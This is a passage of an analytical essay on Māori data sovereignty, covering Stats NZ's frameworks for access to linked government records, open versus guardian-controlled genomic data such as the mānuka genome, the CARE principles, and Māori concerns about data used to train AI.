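The assessor rates the answers high, medium or low, and the fourth step is to choose a level of governance:

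- For highly sensitive or valuable data, Māori control it or share control in a partnership.
- For data in the middle, the agency consults Māori about its use or discloses the use to them.
- For data at the bottom, the agency can use an open licence or put the data in the public domain.

An iwi's membership register would presumably reach the top level, while traffic counts would probably be excluded at the first or second step. Only the top level gives Māori authority in any strong sense. At the middle level, the agency listens to Māori, or only informs them, and then makes the decision itself.

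The ratings are confusing because high sensitivity is a reason for more Māori control, while high community support and high expertise are reasons to worry less. The presentation colours the levels red, orange and green and uses whichever colour is most common. If "high" always means red, a popular project run by trusted researchers could need more supervision than a careless one. It would make more sense to set the level of control from the questions about the data and use the other questions to decide whether to approve the request, but neither the chapter nor the presentation separates them this way.

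The presentation says that agencies must apply the taonga test together with iwi or Māori Treaty partners, but it doesn't say this about the ten questions. An agency that answered those questions alone could rate its own project at the level where it only has to tell Māori what it is doing.

### A score out of 40

Stats NZ adapted the ten concepts for requests to use the IDI, its database of linked government records. In the slides *The 5 Safes Framework & Tikanga*, Paranihi, the agency's senior Māori adviser, matched two concepts to each of the five existing tests, known as the Five Safes. The agency had been reviewing every application from a Māori perspective since December 2017. For example, when researchers proposed a study of risk factors for violent crime, it asked who was advising them on cultural matters and told them to consider the effects on Māori families and iwi.

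In June 2019, Hudson presented a version with points in conference slides also titled *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. Suppose researchers want to link hospital and school records to find out whether asthma keeps children out of class. The points available in the table are Hudson's, but the scores are invented.

| Test | What earns points | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Experience of Māori topics (2), existing relationships with the communities (2) | 4 | 1 |
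| Safe projects | Accountability to the community (3), value for Māori and New Zealand (3) | 6 | 5 |
| Safe settings | Māori involvement in decisions (5), institutional policies (5) | 10 | 6 |
| Safe data | Shared objectives (5), explaining how the use departs from the original purpose (5) | 10 | 7 |
| Safe outputs | Accessibility and awareness of the impact on Māori (5), identifying sensitivities (5) | 10 | 8 |
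| Total | | 40 | 27 |

The researchers scored one point under "safe people", for experience, and none for relationships. Their total of 27 looks respectable even though they don't know anybody in the communities they are studying. Having those relationships would have added at most two points. The three items that deal most directly with the community's role (relationships, accountability and involvement in decisions) are together worth ten points, so a project with zero on all three could still score 30.

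Hudson's slides have no pass mark and no minimum for any row, so it is unclear whether a score of 27 would be enough. A minimum for relationships would solve the problem more reliably than requiring a higher total.

The points also changed what the concepts measure. In 2017, tapu was about how sensitive the data is. In the 2019 table, researchers earn points for identifying the sensitivities, so a request to use highly sensitive data could get full marks if the application describes the risks well. The original questions helped decide how much control Māori should have, whereas the table mostly grades the application.

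### What Stats NZ kept

The published framework, Stats NZ's *Ngā Tikanga Paihere* (2020), no longer uses points. The agency had developed it with Hudson from 2018. It keeps all ten concepts but gives each one an expectation and a list of things to consider. Under whakapapa, for example, researchers should establish suitable relationships with communities "before undertaking substantive research". The asthma team could no longer make up for its missing relationships with good marks on other concepts, though a reviewer would still have to judge which relationships are suitable.

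The framework is still in use. The Social Investment Agency's *Introduction to the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI)* (June 2026), a presentation for organisations that might supply data, says that Stats NZ manages access using both the Five Safes and Ngā Tikanga Paihere.

Staff look for gaps in an application and recommend ways to fix them. Once the applicant has provided the relevant information, they recommend approval to the Government Statistician. Stats NZ also applies the framework to research on other marginalised groups, and says that the framework does not necessarily restrict sensitive research. This is a sensible way to improve research, and it probably catches projects that would pass under the Five Safes alone. But the recommendation goes to a Crown official, and the guidelines do not give iwi a veto. By the network's definitions, the framework helps the Crown take tikanga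 (Māori customary practice) into account more than it gives Māori control.

The *Data application form* from HQSC, the government's health quality and safety agency, requires researchers to explain their arrangements for Māori data governance under the network's principles. The management group of the national mortality review function assesses the answers. Applicants who are not working with Māori data can write "NA", so the applicant alone decides whether the data are Māori data, which is the first decision in Hudson's procedure.

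Iwi leaders have their own framework, the *Māori data governance model* by Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023). Hudson did not co-write it. Te Kāhui Raraunga published the model and holds its copyright, whereas the Crown holds the copyright in Ngā Tikanga Paihere.

### Who speaks for Māori?

Hudson says there are more than 100 iwi. A request to link national hospital and school records could affect members of all of them, so getting permission from each would be impractical. The obvious solution is to choose who decides according to the data. A national Māori body would decide on national records, an iwi on its own register, and the iwi of the area on a mānuka sample taken from its land. This fits the view in the 2017 chapter that collective interests exist at several levels, but it does not help when bodies at different levels disagree. The July 2017 presentation includes the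 question of who should decide what a taonga is, but does not answer it.

A national body made up of iwi leaders would also leave some Māori out. Kukutai writes that the vast majority of Māori record at least one tribal affiliation in the census, so some do not. Their hospital records are as much Māori data as those of other Māori, but no iwi can claim to speak for them. Official records don't reliably show who they are, because the 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori and Stats NZ had to fill the gaps from other government data. The 2023 paper includes the right to define membership among Indigenous peoples' rights, so a body that governs a person's data could also decide that the person isn't a member.

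Hudson and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that tribal communities contain many different voices, and say the right to define should take account of them. Ngā Tikanga Paihere gives more practical advice, which is that researchers should expect different levels of support, including some opposition, and engage with every group throughout. But it does not specify whose opposition would be enough to stop a project.

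### When a person and the group disagree

The network's 2018 principles call for a balance between the rights of individuals and those of their groups. They state that collective Māori rights will prevail "in some contexts" but do not specify which.

In their presentation, Hudson, Kukutai and Cormack propose that individuals consent to having their data included in a combined resource and that collectives govern how people then use it. Individual consent is not enough because research can also harm people who took no part in it. For example, a study that links violent crime to certain families can damage the reputation of relatives, and participants cannot consent on their behalf. The presentation therefore distinguishes an organisation's social licence, which rests on the confidence of individuals, from its cultural licence, which rests on the confidence of iwi and Māori Treaty partners.

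The IDI doesn't fit this division, because much of its data comes from surveys that the law requires people to answer and from their dealings with public services. Yet this strengthens the case for collective governance. Under the network's principles, stronger governance should balance less defined kinds of consent, and people whose data is in the IDI often made no individual choice that a collective decision could override. According to Tukaki (2026), in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*, the Privacy Commissioner has also moved somewhat towards the network's position by saying that protecting privacy and recognising Māori perspectives on data must go together.

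The conflict is much sharper when someone has made a choice. Suppose a Whakatōhea woman with cancer wants to give her genome to a research project. Her iwi claims exclusive rights over its members' genetic data, and the 2023 paper gives the collective a right to refuse. If the iwi could stop her, it would override her wishes about her own body and possibly deny her a chance of treatment.

Hudson's work partly answers this. The 2023 paper gives the right to use data to "individuals and collectives", and his 2019 slides include the principle that people should be able to get data about themselves. On that basis, the iwi could limit what strangers do with her genome but could not keep it from her or her doctors. It is less clear whether she could put it in a public database, where it would also reveal something about relatives who had not agreed.

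## How open Māori data should be: the objections and Hudson's answers

Many geneticists would want the woman's genome in a public database, because data that anyone can use may help the most people. Journals often require this for plant and animal genomes. Te Aika, Liggins and colleagues (2023) write in *Aotearoa genomic data repository* that New Zealand researchers long had to choose between putting a native species' genome in an open overseas archive and publishing in a less prestigious journal. In *Indigenous perspectives on unrestricted access to genomic data*, Hudson summarises a 2020 review in which he and thirty co-authors argue against making such data open by default.

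### The case for open data

In 2019 fifty scientists, including Amann and Baichoo, took the opposite view in *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*. They argued that once researchers have released genomic data under their funder's rules, anyone should be able to analyse it and publish the results without asking permission.

Their main opponents were other scientists. The Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 called for laboratories to release sequences immediately and without restriction, but also for users to respect a laboratory's interest in publishing first. Some laboratories therefore posted their data but still expected others to ask permission to use it, occasionally after the laboratories had published their own papers on it.

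Amann and colleagues think this wastes the data. An outside team may have better methods, or may combine thousands of datasets to answer a question the original laboratory never considered. Even citing that many datasets is hard, and asking permission for each would be unworkable. Scientists in poorer institutions cannot afford much sequencing but can analyse what others share. Sharing also gives taxpayers more from the data they paid for. Permanent identifiers that track each dataset, and promotion rules that give credit for producing data, would reward the laboratories.

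Amann and colleagues' proposal makes an exception for sensitive human data but no similar exception for plants. They expect informed consent to shrink the human exception if participants know in advance that researchers will share their data as openly as possible. They also want to protect public data from proposals to extend the Nagoya Protocol to digital sequences. The protocol is an international agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources.

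The argument covers only data already released with ethical approval, so an iwi that keeps the mānuka genome private does not break the rule. But Amann and colleagues want researchers to make sequences freely available by the time they submit a paper, which would leave an iwi little opportunity to refuse.

### What Hudson wants instead

Hudson and his co-authors want each community to decide whether its data goes into an open or a controlled database, so their case for data sovereignty is not a demand to lock data away. They write in the 2020 review that Indigenous views range from unrestricted access to no access, and say they are "not advocating for one position or another".

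A community can also choose a mix of open and controlled access. The data statement in *Population genomics of the critically endangered kākāpō*, a study of a flightless native parrot, lists a public US database for the genome assembly. Readers who want the genomes of 145 modern birds must apply to a committee of the Department of Conservation and Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, the tribal council.

Hudson is much harsher in the 2020 interview *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, where he says that open data "facilitates the appropriation of data resources" and compares this to the way colonial powers extracted physical resources from Indigenous lands. He is also blunter in his blog summary of the review, where he denies that more open science creates greater benefits for society. The review itself accepts that unrestricted access can help innovation.

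The interview and the review fit together if Hudson is objecting in the interview to openness imposed by others. An iwi that publishes its own data has exercised its authority, whatever a company then does with the data. The two fit less well if he meant his words in the interview literally, because open data would then enrich large companies no matter who chose to open it, and Hudson would have a reason to advise every iwi against it. The first reading seems likelier, since he also says in the interview that communities should take part in governing how others use their data.

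The review still takes a side on whether data should be open or restricted by default. If data stays restricted until a community agrees to release it, a community that has no time to answer ends up with closed data.

### Who gains from openness

In the interview, Hudson answers the claim that openness produces the most benefit by saying that open data concentrates value in large businesses, because rich countries have far more technological capacity to generate value from data. The review adds that people defend open access mainly by its expected benefits, while Indigenous communities have carried substantial risks from genomic research and seen few of the benefits.

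The comparison with land is only partly right. A settler who took a field deprived the iwi of it, but a company that copies the mānuka genome leaves the original file where it was. The iwi loses bargaining power instead, because a company that can download the sequence has no need to offer a share of the profits. If someone copied a membership register, the iwi's members would lose their privacy. It is hard to see what Māori would lose if someone copied traffic counts.

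Amann and colleagues' point about poorer institutions also applies to Māori, since an iwi researcher with no sequencing budget gains from open data. Neither side measures who has gained, so Hudson's reply does not refute the claim that openness produces the most total benefit. It does show how the total could rise while Māori end up worse off.

One argument for openness is that the public funds the data, and Amann and colleagues want to maximise the benefit to the people who pay for it. Hudson and his co-authors answer that nobody should presume "the public" and Indigenous peoples have the same interests, and that much public data ends up with private companies.

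Māori pay taxes too, but so does everyone else, so this answer doesn't cancel the taxpayers' claim. The claim seems right for traffic counts. But public funding can't settle the question by itself, because the government also pays for hospital records, and hardly anyone thinks it should publish them.

### Consent and ethics review

For human data, Amann and colleagues rely on ethics approval and informed consent. Hudson and his co-authors object that ethics committees largely lack Indigenous members, and that neither a researcher nor a participant can know every future use. Their example is All of Us, a US government project to collect genetic, environmental and lifestyle data from more than a million people. In 2019 the National Congress of American Indians called on the project's funder to get consent from tribal nations before collecting data from their members, and to let the nations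 oversee it afterwards.

The objection about future uses is stronger than the one about committees, which a government could answer by appointing Indigenous members. Still, people can knowingly agree to uses that nobody can predict, and Amann and colleagues propose roughly that. Hudson and his co-authors suggest "dynamic consent", in which participants can revisit their choices over time, and formal agreements that cover the risks to the community.

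Dynamic consent only works if somebody controls access, because a participant who changes her mind cannot recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. An iwi that starts with restricted access can open the data later, but it can hardly restrict data it has already opened. This seems to be a good reason for caution with human genomes.

Participant consent does not protect mānuka, because research on a plant has no participants to ask. Unless the plant's guardians have a say, a laboratory may need only the landowner's agreement.

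### Would restrictions hurt science or Māori health?

If fewer researchers can study Māori genomes, doctors may learn less about the diseases of Māori patients. Hudson and his co-authors reply that genomic studies already leave out most Indigenous people, and that sharing control will build the trust they need to take part. They think a bad history with researchers is a likely cause of their absence, but they also list a lack of funding and local infrastructure, which control over data would not fix.

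Some evidence for the link between trust and participation comes from language technology. Sapignoli and Hudson's *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a campaign by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the upper North Island, to collect recordings for speech recognition. In ten days, 2,500 people contributed more than 200,000 phrases, or about 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku's licence reserves the data for uses that benefit Māori.

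Māori control evidently didn't deter these people. But Te Hiku could draw on about thirty years of local relationships, and nobody ran the same campaign under an open licence for comparison. Reading a sentence aloud is also a much smaller favour than giving a DNA sample.

The closest health example is Rakeiora, a prototype research platform that links whole genomes to healthcare records and genealogical knowledge. Scimex's *'Hard wiring' Indigenous values into a genomics platform* reports that guardians can approve or deny research applications at any point and that a "walled garden" protects participants' data. According to GA4GH, the international genomics alliance whose technical standards the platform uses, Māori and non-Māori researchers designed Rakeiora with Māori communities. The platform shows that researchers can link sensitive records without publishing them. It is too early to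 tell whether it will lead more Māori to take part in research or improve their care.

The Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, which Te Aika and colleagues built, stores genomes from New Zealand's native plants and animals and lets guardians decide who may use them. It received fifteen requests in about its first eighteen months. Guardians approved eight, rejected four and were still considering three. All four rejected applicants had failed to explain what they wanted the data for, even after a reminder. Decisions took days to weeks, depending on when the guardians could meet.

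So guardians had not turned anybody away on principle, and the delays were tolerable for a single project. But fifteen requests is a small number for a repository with 28 projects, and the figures omit researchers who saw the form and chose another species. A team that wanted to compare thousands of genomes could not wait for a separate meeting about each one.

Some conditions are also demanding. *The genome of New Zealand trevally*, a paper on a native fish, requires applicants to show that the trevally data will improve Māori well-being. This could be difficult for someone who only wants to study how fish evolve.

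On this evidence, controlled access slows some research but doesn't stop it. The claim that it will improve Māori health by increasing participation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### The mānuka genome and the cost of control

Controlled access is already routine for human data. Researchers who want to use UK Biobank or dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic and health data, have to apply to a committee, which checks that the project fits what participants agreed to. Hudson and his co-authors want to extend this arrangement to communities.

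New Zealand has done so with mānuka. In 2019 scientists at Plant and Food Research, a government institute, published the first assembly of the mānuka genome, using samples from the area of the iwi Rangitāne o Manawatū. They consulted the iwi only "after the fact", but the discussions led to a consensus that the sequence should not be freely available, so it went into the repository.

Anyone can see that the mānuka dataset exists. A researcher who wants to use it fills in a form that covers the project's purpose, its funding, any commercial plans, and its risks and benefits for Māori. Repository staff check that the form is complete and pass it to a contact at Rangitāne, who returns the decision. The researcher then has to accept conditions. A typical set includes these:

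- The researcher may not share the data or upload it anywhere else.
- The researcher must offer the guardians a part in any commercial opportunity.
- Access ends after twelve months, when the researcher deletes every copy.

In slides on the proposed repository, Hudson (2019) described the data as "Not a 'public' resource" and named a Māori panel at Genomics Aotearoa, the research programme behind the repository, as the decision maker. In practice, the guardians of each dataset decide, and in 2023 the programme was still setting up a Māori advisory group to oversee the whole repository.

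Leaving the decision with each dataset's guardians partly settles who speaks for mānuka. Rangitāne controls the sequence from its own area, and a representative of another iwi, Ngāti Porou, approved a separate study of mānuka bred from trees within its boundaries, so neither iwi has to claim the whole species. But this also limits what control can achieve, because mānuka also grows in Australia, and a laboratory there could sequence a local plant and publish the result.

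The more immediate problem is that guardians assess requests in their own time, without pay. Te Aika and colleagues worry that this puts an unfair burden on the guardians. They suggest charging applicants or the researchers who deposit data, having research institutions pay their Māori partners, or including the cost in government funding. When they wrote, the repository itself had funding only until late 2024.

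The repository started with nine datasets, according to NeSI's *Building a treaty-compliant data archive for New Zealand's taonga species*. It has since added more. A later paper, *The Complete Chromosome‐Level Genome and Mitogenome Assembly of Seriola lalandi lalandi*, reports that a kingfish genome is held there and that access requires permission from Patuharakeke, the Māori group in whose area the fish was living.

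*Revisiting genetic data stewardship practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) discusses plans for a reference database of DNA barcodes, the short sequences that identify species, and calls for Māori data sovereignty in managing such data. A database of the country's wildlife would involve far more guardians than a single mānuka sequence does. Controlled access is practical for a dataset with a known origin and a few applicants a year, but it is much less clear that volunteers could run it for a national collection.

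### FAIR, CARE and labels

Many scientists manage data by the FAIR principles, which ask for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. These principles are about the data itself. Hudson co-wrote a second set, the CARE principles, which came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana and are about people and purposes:

- **Collective benefit:** the community should gain from the data.
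- **Authority to control:** the community should govern how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should answer to the community and help it build its own skills.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and well-being should come first at every stage.

Hudson wants researchers to follow both the FAIR and CARE principles, and the mānuka dataset shows that they can. "Accessible" in FAIR means that there is a clear way to get the data, which can include an application form. The two sets of principles conflict when guardians refuse a request, because the applicant then can't reuse the data. CARE has no standard for judging whether a refusal is reasonable.

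Information about a sequence's history can also be lost as the sequence passes from one database to another. Open archives increasingly record the country of origin, but a user can't tell from "New Zealand" which iwi to contact. The labels from Local Contexts, of which Hudson was a co-director in 2020, are meant to fix this. A community writes the text of a label on the Local Contexts website, and the repository displays the label as an icon on the dataset's page, linked to the full text. Software can read the label too, so the label can stay attached when somebody copies the record.

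A label gives users information but does not bind them. Someone who downloads a labelled file from an open archive can ignore the label, whereas researchers must accept conditions before they get the mānuka genome. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for controlled access where misuse would do serious harm. They are more useful for data that is already public, or that an iwi is happy to share if users give credit and get in touch about commercial plans.

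### AI training

AI developers collect text and recordings in bulk, often without dealing with the people who made them. Sapignoli and Hudson report that participants in discussions at a 2025 United Nations event named the extraction of Indigenous data for AI training as a concrete risk. Hudson raised the same problem of secondary use about linked government records. In RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi leaders' data trust, says people have provided data "but not really with the permission" to use it in developing AI.

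Permission is harder to establish than this suggests. A University of Waikato report that Te Taka Keegan wrote for Hudson's research project lists public sources of Māori-language text, including Wikipedia articles, government documents and theses. People who write for Wikipedia agree to broad reuse by releasing their words under an open licence, but an iwi whose stories appear in an article may not have agreed to any use of them.

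Keegan, who previously led the development of Google's Māori-language interface, argues that when AI systems learn and distribute an Indigenous language without Indigenous oversight, they displace the authority of the people who kept it alive. But he thinks building an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much, so he proposes adapting existing models and giving them controlled access to collections of Māori knowledge. Such a system could protect those collections, but it would still depend on a model trained by someone else, possibly on Māori text used without consulting Māori.

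Sapignoli and Hudson accept that Indigenous projects cannot be fully independent of other people's infrastructure. They describe four overlapping approaches to AI. Communities can use it as it is, or refuse it. They can adapt it with their own data, as Te Hiku did for speech recognition. They can "decolonise" it by challenging who owns and governs it, or "indigenise" it by redesigning it around Indigenous ideas. Hudson's project set out to decolonise and indigenise AI but mostly adapted existing tools.

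In the 2020 interview, Hudson said the task was to find a way to pool data without centralising it. The geneticist Keolu Fox has proposed something similar. He wants small, renewable-powered data centres on tribal land in the United States, under tribal control. These would give communities more control over new data, but could not retrieve text that developers have already copied.

Te Kāhui Raraunga published an AI framework in October 2025. RNZ reports that the framework calls for regular bias checks, clear accountability, and the ability to leave or change a system that proves prejudiced. It also recommends an independent monitoring body, a government-wide AI policy and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Mikaere says the aim is "not about restriction, but it's about distinction", and hopes New Zealand will become known for ethical AI.

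The register would be especially useful, because an iwi cannot object to a use that it doesn't know about. But the framework only recommends these measures and cannot compel agencies to adopt them. The government's advice to companies, data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, describes Māori data sovereignty as a right to collect and own data and to choose who uses it. That is stronger than the "interests" in the Data and Statistics Act, but it is only guidance. It advises businesses to work out why they need Māori data and to document how their AI uses it. Businesses can do this only if they know they have Māori data, and a company that licenses a model from an overseas developer may have no way of finding out.
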